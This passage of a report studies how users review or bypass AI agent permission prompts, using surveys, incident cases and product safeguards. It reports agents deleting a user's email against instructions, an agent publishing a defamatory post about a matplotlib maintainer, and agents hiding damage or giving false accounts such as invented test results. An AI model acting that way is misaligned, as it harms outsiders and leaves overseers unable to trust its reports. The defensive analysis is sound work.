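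Of the 203 developers, 64% often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve at least one type without close review (61% versus 67%, a gap that could easily be chance).

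Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. But a careful weighing of risk does not easily explain two of their other results. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types.

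These developers may rely on later tests and reviews, which can catch faulty code but can't undo a data leak. Some respondents may also have simply given high answers throughout the survey.

Personal habit seems to matter too. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% could include each developer's judgements about particular activities, so this doesn't show that developers ignore the task. Still, developers who granted more autonomy did not report using more safeguards to compensate.

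### The reasons in the model's terms

The stated reasons for checking less fit three of the model's quantities fairly well.

| Quantity | Reasons people give for checking less |
|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Constant interruptions, deadlines, too much to read |
| Chance of harm | Reliable agent so far, trusted vendor, familiar request, action that fits the task |
| Private loss | Isolated environment, unimportant task, work that is easy to restore |

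Users mostly leave their chance of catching a harmful action out of the reasons they give. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of agent behaviour as partial or absent, and 62.6% of survey respondents sometimes doubt that an agent is doing what it claims. But neither study reports anyone skipping prompts because they would probably miss the dangerous one anyway. That would be one of the better reasons to skip them, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers blocked. People who overestimate how often they catch harmful actions may read prompts with little benefit, or feel safer than they are after a quick glance.

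### Whether harm to other people counts

Neither study reports harm to outsiders as a separate reason for checking more, though concern for others may partly explain some of the answers. Among the 203 developers, 65% want an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 68% are very or extremely concerned about leaks of personal data, some of which presumably belongs to customers. About three in ten practitioners in the other survey are more careful at work than on personal projects, which could reflect concern for the employer, fear of a reprimand, or both.

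The liability share does appear, as a worry about blame. Among the developers, 46% worry that they will have to answer for code they don't fully understand or that no longer feels like their own.

Other people's interests also seem to play a small part in users' decisions outside professional software work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI agent. Trust in the agent was most strongly linked to wanting more automation, and prior use and expected savings were also linked to it. Whether a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Effects on strangers would probably matter even less, though the survey didn't ask about them.

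However, users who want an agent to do a whole task may still want it to ask for approval along the way. One respondent would let an agent find appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming any.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first before emailing a professor, rating this 4.65 out of 5. They may have wanted this because an email can't be unsent or because someone else sees it, but only one task was of this kind, so the results can't separate the two reasons. The researchers describe the risk as one to the student's own reputation, so even when an action affects someone else, users may care mainly about the harm to themselves.

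Researchers' categories can also hide concern for outsiders. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. They defined risk as harm to the user's data, systems or compliance with rules, so a post about harm to a stranger fit no obvious category. Together, the studies suggest that people seldom volunteer harm to others as a reason, but none tested whether people would consider it if someone pointed it out.

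### Employees who break company rules

The closest reliable survey of rule-breaking at work covers AI tools in general and predates most workplace use of agents. Researchers at Melbourne Business School worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The school's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Half felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and two-thirds had used AI output at work without evaluating it.

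The first of these figures depends on employees knowing the rules. Only two in five said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many of those who admitted a breach may have been thinking of general confidentiality rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a software organisation where 59 of 65 respondents either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. Employees in that position can fail to report real breaches or report breaches of rules that don't exist.

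Some users also break rules because they lack good alternatives. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* found that physicians used unauthorised AI tools mainly to make up for the lack of approved ones. An employee who bypasses a slow safeguard to finish a job has similar reasons, though in a hospital the person at risk may be a patient. But using an unapproved chatbot differs from turning off an agent's prompts, so the figure of almost half is not an estimate of how many employees break company rules by bypassing safeguards.

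### How far the answers can be trusted

People may describe how they would like to behave rather than how they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. People may also abandon firm limits in practice. Many of Yan's participants, who did not work in software, approved actions they had just ruled out. The 61.7% who said they would never grant access to sensitive data were therefore probably stating an intention rather than predicting their behaviour.

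Users' reasons for bypassing safeguards are harder to verify than their habits. A developer who blames a deadline may be right, or may have stopped reading approval prompts months earlier and thought of the deadline only when a researcher asked. Self-reports are therefore better evidence that a burden exists than that it caused a particular bypass. Researchers could test the deadline explanation by comparing users' answers with records of their sessions before and after a deadline.

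Both practitioner studies also relied on volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts or social media. People with strong views about agents were probably more likely to take part. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to which reasons are common among engaged software professionals, and small differences between them mean little.

A developer can run an agent in an isolated environment and restore an earlier version of the code, but a consumer whose agent books flights usually can't do the equivalent. Developers also lose little by refusing an agent access to email, because a coding agent rarely needs it. A consumer who wants help with an overflowing inbox has to grant that access.

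The less technical samples are not very typical of ordinary users either. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 88% of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and more than half used language models daily. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to set permissions for an imagined future assistant. The 203 US participants differed widely, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another, according to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026). Neither study showed participants a real prompt during a real task.

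The Reddit posts do come from people using a real agent, though these were early adopters and one person may have written many of the posts. Like the developers, some of these users resented repeated requests for approval. One asked how to stop a computer from requesting permission "to do things I am asking it to do", and thought the requests meant the set-up was faulty. Of the 44,767 posts that described a result of using the agent, 15.5% were mainly about the money or computing resources it used and 2.3% were mainly about risk. In a sample of the risk posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, users described the access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered.

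## Incident reports: who bears the loss when checks are off

Users seldom mention harm to other people when they explain how carefully they check an agent. Similarly, most public reports of agent accidents seem to come from people describing damage to their own work. The largest collection, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, contains 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 come from GitHub issues, where people publicly report software faults. The collection excludes cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

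### What the 290 reports contain

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage from it.

The researchers list user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. These counts add up to 111, so at least six reports fall into both groups.

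Prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80 cases if users had caught harmful actions as rarely as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, and about 48 if they had caught them at the rate in Yan's experiment. Other safeguards don't depend on the user's attention. One Cursor user switched off the editor's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection would probably have worked even if the user hadn't been watching.

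How much users lost depended heavily on whether they had another copy of their files. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% involved permanent loss. Some people lost personal documents they had never backed up, and others lost work they had not yet saved to the project's version history.

The study records what kind of file an agent damaged, but not who owned it. Overwritten and deleted files make up 83% of the harmful cases, and most of these were presumably the user's own or an employer's. The other 17% are leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys. Leaks are more likely to hurt other people, because a key to a company's database also exposes its customers.

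Leaks are also harder to notice. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell, the affected user never found out, typically because a password or key had leaked. Users can't rely on the agent to tell them, either. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. A user who turns off the prompts and relies on the agent's summary may therefore miss the damage.

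### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

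Her real inbox was much larger. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds the limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part, which is called compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then began moving messages to the trash in bulk. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue sending four messages in three minutes, the last an order to stop in capital letters, while the commands kept running. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

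Yue had no safeguard that the software enforced. If each deletion had needed her approval, losing the instruction would have made no difference. The agent also had more access than the task required, since it could have suggested deletions without being able to make them.

Yue wanted the agent to ask first, thought it would, and had removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings. Her posts don't make clear whether OpenClaw's defaults or her own settings let the deletions run without approval. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had made her overconfident. Her weeks of testing were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction and so could not have revealed this fault.

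Yue bore the loss herself, and it may have been small. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshots excluded recent messages and a list of emails to keep, which fits the lower figure better. People can usually recover messages from the trash for a while. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, the administrator of an organisation's Gmail accounts can also restore many permanently deleted messages for 25 days, but it isn't known whether Yue's account belonged to an organisation.

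The deletions did hardly any harm to anyone but Yue, so making her liable for harm to others would not have changed her decision. She needed to know that her instruction could drop out of the text the model was working from. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found unfollowed instructions in 56 of its 290 reports. In 38 the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text (some reports involve both). A more obedient model would help only with the first problem. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and saved a rule to get explicit approval in future, but that rule was also only text, which the model could ignore or lose.

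### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a free charting library for Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the change. Willison (2026) records in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh.

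In his first post about the incident, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh explains that the agent had looked up his past contributions and personal information. The agent's post of about 1,100 words accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's fourth post, also in the AI Incident Database, quotes their account. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and gave it short replies and little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the agent's post before it went out, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

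Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote the post. The first explanation fits the agent's activity, since it published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part. If they ordered the attack, the case was deliberate misuse of an agent, and a permission prompt would not have helped.

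If the operator's account is true, they chose to let the agent publish without review. They did run it in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept their personal data from leaking. This safeguard lowered the operator's own loss but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent's job included posting in public.

The operator had told the agent to blog so that they could follow its work. Reading the posts before publication would have taken no longer than reading them afterwards, although the agent would sometimes have had to wait. The operator's own data was protected and they were unlikely to have to compensate anyone, so even that small inconvenience could outweigh their private benefit from checking.

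Shambaugh bore the loss instead, spending hours that day writing a reply to protect his reputation. In his second post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. That figure is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers.

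Making the operator pay would have been difficult. Because OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, no company could shut the agent down. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent did. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) notes that the agent's GitHub account was ten days old, so it had no reputation to lose. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown. Even if the law held the operator responsible, their expected liability share was probably close to zero.

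The outcome was different when the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. According to his third post, in the AI Incident Database, the site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site had a reputation to protect. Shambaugh concludes that people need a way to trace agents to their operators.

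### Checking work passed on to maintainers

The attack was unusual, but unreviewed contributions like the one that led to it have become common. Somebody has to check a proposed change before it goes into software that other people rely on. If an agent submits a change that the contributor hasn't read or tested, the maintainer is the first person to check it instead of the second.

Suppose an agent sends out ten changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. An operator who skips the reviews saves two and a half hours a day. If the maintainers who receive the changes spend as long on each, they lose that time instead. An eleventh change takes the operator almost no effort, so the operator has little reason to stop at ten.

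Matplotlib's policy shifts some of this work back to the contributor. Someone who must explain a change has to read it first, so sending a bad one takes more effort. The policy works without courts or payments, but volunteers still spend time closing pull requests that break it.

The lost time can include work done before the agent arrived. MJ Rathbun took a task that matplotlib had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it, because the purpose was to teach a newcomer. When an agent takes such a task, it uses up that preparation and no newcomer learns from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so matplotlib did not lose useful code by refusing the agent's change.

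Security reports create a similar burden. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes a project that stopped paying for reports of security flaws to discourage automated, low-quality submissions. This also ended payment for people who check their findings carefully. Popular projects have received most of the unwanted reports so far, and maintainers of smaller ones fear they will be next.

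Maintainers would also lose useful information if they refused everything from agents. Axios also reports that an Anthropic model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and volunteers would presumably want to hear about some of them. A report that someone has confirmed saves maintainers work, whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

Skipped reviews are only one reason for the flood of low-quality contributions. Shambaugh recalls that the earlier problem was people copying AI output into contributions by hand, and a person can read bad code and send it anyway. A participant in Scientific Python's *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions* also complains of many low-quality requests. These accounts all describe a real burden, but none gives its size in hours.

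### OpenClaw installations open to the internet

Users control OpenClaw through a web page, whether it runs on their own computer or a rented server. If other computers can reach that page, an intruder who gets past its protection can use whatever the agent can use, including email and messaging accounts.

Two security companies counted these reachable pages in early 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes growth from about 1,000 installations to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard's count differs by source. Its own report, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives a higher figure than SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), and a news report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives the highest of the three.

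| Source | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Control pages with either of the product's two earlier names, on January 31 | 21,639 |
| SiliconANGLE | Internet addresses hosting a control page, reported on February 9 | 28,663 |
| SecurityScorecard | Installations found in the first 24 hours of scanning | More than 40,000 |
| *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed* | SecurityScorecard's running total | More than 135,000 |

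Part of the difference is probably real growth, since people were installing OpenClaw very quickly and SecurityScorecard updated its total every 15 minutes. The methods also differ. Censys searched for page titles with the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed pages already using the name OpenClaw. One address can host several installations, so counting addresses gives a different result from counting installations. The figures are snapshots of a changing population, so averaging them would be a mistake.

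None of these counts shows how many machines were unlocked. Censys found that most of the pages it could reach still asked for an access token, which works like a password. But outdated software can make that protection useless, and SecurityScorecard found many installations without the available security fixes. SiliconANGLE reports that 12,812 installations were open to takeover. It puts the exploitable share at 63%, while SecurityScorecard's own article puts it at 35.4%, so the share evidently depended on the date or the definition.

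The missing safeguard was a limit on who could reach the control page, and the sources disagree about whether users removed it. Censys describes an installation that accepts only local connections by default, whereas SiliconANGLE, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, describes one open to every network. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the software defaults to local access on an ordinary computer but listens for connections from elsewhere inside a container, which may explain the disagreement. Whether outsiders can then reach it depends on how the user or hosting company has set up the container. This documentation is more recent than the scans, so the defaults may have been different in January.

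If the container default was already in place, some users may have opened the agent to outsiders while trying to isolate it. Others probably exposed the page deliberately, to reach their agent from another device without setting up the protected connection the documentation recommended. Only the second group made a choice that could be called rational. SecurityScorecard also found many exposed installations concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggests people were copying the same insecure set-up.

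For a user who does know, the decision depends on how much of the damage they would bear. Suppose, using invented values, that closing the page takes half an hour, worth $30, and that a takeover would cost the user $500 and other people $2,000. Closing the page is worthwhile for the user if the chance of a takeover is above 6%, and for everyone combined if it is above 1.2%. At a 3% chance, it would be rational for the user to leave the page open, even though doing so would be harmful overall.

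An intruder could seriously harm others by sending messages from the owner's accounts or by joining many hijacked machines into a botnet, a network that criminals use to attack other targets. SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence thought it "pretty safe to say" that somebody would try this. He also expected criminals to be interested in mining cryptocurrency on the machines, at the expense of whoever pays for the computing. These were predictions, not reports of actual attacks.

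There is much less evidence of actual harm. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breaches, about 2% of the addresses in its February 9 count. This suggests that intruders had already compromised some of these systems, but not that they got in through OpenClaw or used the machines against anyone else. Fortune (2026) reports 14 OpenClaw add-ons that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers. Users had installed the add-ons, so the infections didn't require an exposed control page, and those users were the first people harmed.

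If a botnet of these machines attacked someone, the victim would have trouble recovering the loss from the owners. The victim might trace an internet address to a hosting company and then to a customer, but each of several thousand owners would have caused only a small part of the damage. Pursuing any one of them would probably cost more than it brought in.

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

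Public incident reports are not a representative sample. A user who loses files to an agent knows which product to complain about and where, but a stranger whose data leaks may never learn that an agent was involved. Incident collections therefore probably understate losses to third parties relative to losses to users. They also overrepresent incidents that make good stories. Yue's inbox incident made the news partly because she works on AI safety, and Shambaugh had the time and knowledge to investigate his attacker.

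Incident records can be unreliable. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary of Yue's case that attributes the deletions to the agent ignoring her safety rule. Yue said that compaction had removed the rule. Someone who used the summary to choose a remedy might look for a more obedient model instead of an enforced prompt.

The reports also can't show which product is safer, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 file-damage reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users or a busier complaints page.

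The same problem affects any estimate of how dangerous bypass is. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that bypass adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and some describe weaknesses that had harmed nobody. People who turned off the prompts may also be less willing to report what happened, or may have been working in containers where little could go wrong.

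## Product designs and defaults compared

A product's design largely determines how much a safeguard burdens the user and how much harm it prevents. Designers can change the user's decision by making the safe option easy or the unsafe one awkward to reach. Either approach can work without the user being more attentive.

### How automated review works

Automated review makes checking cheap because it takes almost none of the user's time. Anthropic describes how auto mode handles each action:

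1. The software allows anything on a fixed list of safe operations, such as reading and searching files, and anything that the user's narrow allow-rules cover.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder.
3. A model gives every other action a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning about it before deciding.
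5. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the quick check alone and then both checks together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
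|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check interrupts the user less often by lowering the rate of wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. A session starts prompting again after 20 wrong blocks, which would take about 235 actions at the higher rate and about 5,000 at the lower one. However, the second check also lets more harmful actions through.

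Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on whether other people's losses are counted. In the worked example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and sorting out a wrong block takes a minute, worth $1. Over 10,000 actions, the second check saves the user about $810 in wrong blocks but adds expected losses of $208 for the user and $1,040 for other people. With these invented values, the second check leaves the user better off but society as a whole worse off. A company that tunes its reviewer to suit its users may therefore make it too lenient for everyone else.

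The 17% is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may or may not want it to delete the old versions.

Some of auto mode's rules give other people, such as the user's colleagues, some protection even when the user has nothing to lose. By default, auto mode stops the agent from changing shared systems or deleting jobs that the agent didn't create. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewer should also never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to send them anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

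The reviewer also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that such a limit can disappear when the software compresses a long session, which is how Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction. A deny rule, a setting that always blocks a class of actions, remains in force after compression because the software enforces it.

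The benefit of automated review depends on the underlying agent. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models in bypass mode and never in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review. On this test, review prevented many attacks in Codex but almost none in Claude Code, where its benefit must come mainly from catching overreach and honest mistakes. The test excluded both companies' browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

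### Sandboxes and actions that can be undone

A sandbox makes most checks unnecessary by limiting what an action can damage. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only inside the project and gives them no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that both limits are necessary, because an agent with network access could send out any private file it can read.

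Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, though the company doesn't explain how it measured this. A reduction of that size is believable, because 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex.

Cutting prompts by 84% could make the remaining ones worth reading. In the worked example, reading 100 prompts a day costs $2,080 a year and saves the user $680. Reading 16 a day costs about $330 a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least half of the loss that reading all 100 would. It probably does, since the remaining prompts concern actions that reach outside the sandbox. People may also read 16 prompts more carefully than 100.

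Sandboxes differ in how much they cover. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and add-ons still run directly on the computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only or let the agent change files but not delete them. Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Cowork because it can't expect the typical Cowork user to judge a shell command.

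The stricter boundary has drawbacks too. An employer's security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on activity logs they collect afterwards. And once the user connects the agent to an email account, the agent can also do damage outside the virtual machine.

Designers can also reduce the possible loss by making actions reversible. Auto mode does not review edits inside the project because programmers can inspect and undo them through the project's saved history. This makes sense for code, but a writer who keeps the only copy of a manuscript in the project folder may have no way to undo a bad edit, which auto mode would not have reviewed.

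A prompt to confirm an irreversible deletion can have a time limit. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks before running commands that would erase the home directory, and it shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command and the agent carries on with something else. An absent user therefore keeps the protection, and the agent doesn't sit idle all night. In every mode, Cowork also asks before permanently deleting files, according to the workshop guide *2.2 Modes and Governance*.

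### Prompts that state consequences

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt that stated an action's combined effect reduced unsafe approvals but took longer to read. Participants who saw it answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the conventional prompt, but their workload score was 43.0 out of 100 instead of 27.3. They also approved fewer harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

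The software behind this prompt, which tracks where each file's contents came from, can also block actions by itself. In simulated attacks on one small AI model, unauthorised actions went ahead in 5.0% of runs with blocking, compared with 43.3% without it. The model completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with blocking and 104 without it.

Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person only when the software lacks the evidence to decide, which happened in 2 of their 120 harmless test cases. If a person takes 33 seconds to read each prompt, that averages about half a second per action, much less than the five seconds in the worked example. But this low average depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some records and blocked every unclear action, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Asking a person about the unclear actions instead would bring back many of the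 prompts.

### Making the unsafe option harder to reach

Claude Code makes bypass mode harder to enter than auto mode. A user can switch to auto mode by pressing a key during a session, and a prompt for a shell command may include the switch as an option. To use bypass mode, the user must enable it before the session begins. The software also will not start bypass mode from an account with full control of the computer unless it detects a sandbox, and a project's own settings file cannot turn the mode on.

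Users mostly face these obstacles only once. A user can accept the warning and make bypass mode the personal default, after which the unsafe option takes no effort. A warning at the start of every session would deter more people, but it would also annoy those who use bypass mode sensibly inside a container. A warning that appeared only when the software detected no sandbox would be better targeted.

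Administrators can block bypass mode, set the starting mode for everyone in the organisation, or require approval for particular connected tools even in auto mode. This moves the decision to the employer, who would bear more of the damage than the employee would. But the employer still has little reason to consider harm to outsiders beyond what it would cost the company.

A ban on bypass works better when users have an easy alternative. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those actions were harmful.

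### What research proposals and products offer

Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities:

- **Low effort for the user.** Twelve proposals aim for this, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting the right permissions from the task.
- **Precisely defined rules.** Eleven base their rules on formal methods, which leave less room for interpretation.
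- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve enforce the rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, either through ordinary code or by asking the user.

None of the proposals fully combines low effort, predictable enforcement and precisely defined rules. Of the twelve that reduce effort, five also have predictable enforcement and two have precisely defined rules. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write, but they still have to be translated into a form that software can enforce. Yan's experiment found that writing rules can also give people less protection than they expect.

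Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | What users could control | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Allow, ask or block, for each tool | Sometimes approved an action itself when set to ask |
| Claude Cowork | Which folders it could use | No setting to withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each covered action | No way to approve in advance |
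| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | Acted there without asking |
| Codex | Prompts or automated review | Review covered every tool in a session or none |

The commercial agents usually let people change their permissions later, while only 6 of the 21 proposals clearly allow this. The option matters because a user's first choice may reflect a single deadline or harmless task.

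The products in the table have since changed. Anthropic now offers manual approval, automated review and a mode with no checks in its browser extension and desktop app. But the table still shows how a poor range of options can make bypassing safeguards more attractive. A Codex user who wanted automated review for shell commands but approval prompts for email couldn't have both, so they had to accept either too many interruptions or too little control.

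*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites products from early 2026 as evidence that people can't be replaced as reviewers. Its April survey covered 21 products, of which 15 asked for approval during a task, 16 limited what the agent could reach and 14 accepted written policies. It found none that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Claude Code made such a reviewer its default four months later, so this part of the argument no longer holds.

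Its other main argument has held up better. Requests often leave out facts that only the user knows, and no reviewer, however capable, can infer them. Auto mode's difficulty in judging consent is consistent with this. Designers can have the agent ask the user about unclear instructions, which are much less frequent than shell commands.

### The change of default in August 2026

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on the individual and team plans (see also Hall 2026, in *PSA*). The effect on users depended on what they or their administrators had already chosen.

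| Claude Code user | What happened |
|---|---|
| Subscriber who had never set a starting mode | New sessions began in auto mode, with a notice |
| Subscriber who had set a different one | The setting stayed, but the software could ask once about switching |
| Team member whose administrator had set one | Nothing changed |
| Enterprise, API or cloud customer | Auto mode stayed optional at first |

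Individuals could return to manual approval by pressing a key or changing a setting. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The exceptions were organisations with a special set-up for US health-privacy law and automated runs with nobody at the keyboard. In those runs, the software refuses any action that would need a prompt unless someone has approved it in advance.

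The opt-out protected bypass users from the change more than it protected careful reviewers. Anthropic kept bypass mode for users who had saved it as their default and declined to switch. Manual approval was already the default, so users who read every prompt had no reason to save a setting, and their new sessions changed automatically. Vonk (2026), who had already chosen auto mode, objected in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also covers people who have never thought about it.

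Auto mode tightened control for users with broad allow-rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because it suspends those rules. It doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A user with the Python rule who returns to manual approval may feel safer, but Python commands will then run without a prompt or an automated review.

A week before the switch, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's extra computing. It gave no reason. One likely explanation is that a fee would have made the safe option more expensive than bypass mode, which has no reviewer to pay for. At the worked example's rate of a fifth of a cent per action, 25,000 actions a year would cost about $50. That is far less than the expected private loss the reviewer prevents, but users would see the charge without seeing the accidents it prevented. Some enterprise and API customers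 still pay for separate review requests.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other apps for individual and team subscribers. The evidence for this wider change is weaker because the published test results all concern Claude Code, and the 17% and 0.4% figures may not apply to an agent that sends messages or changes shared documents.

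### How well defaults stick

Under Claude Code's old default, many users added allow-rules, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The other sessions did not, even though bypass mode would have removed almost all the interruptions. Some users in those sessions may have preferred the prompts, and others may never have looked for an alternative.

Users also seem to have kept the old default less often as they gained experience. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones. Experience may not be the only cause, because people who keep using a coding agent may differ from those who give up. But a default that interrupts people every few minutes repeatedly gives them a reason to change it.

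Auto mode interrupts users much less, so more of them should stay with it. That would help people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off, but it would also keep careful reviewers in a mode they never chose. Anthropic's October update didn't say how many people had switched back, so there is no direct measure yet.

### Who gains from the new default

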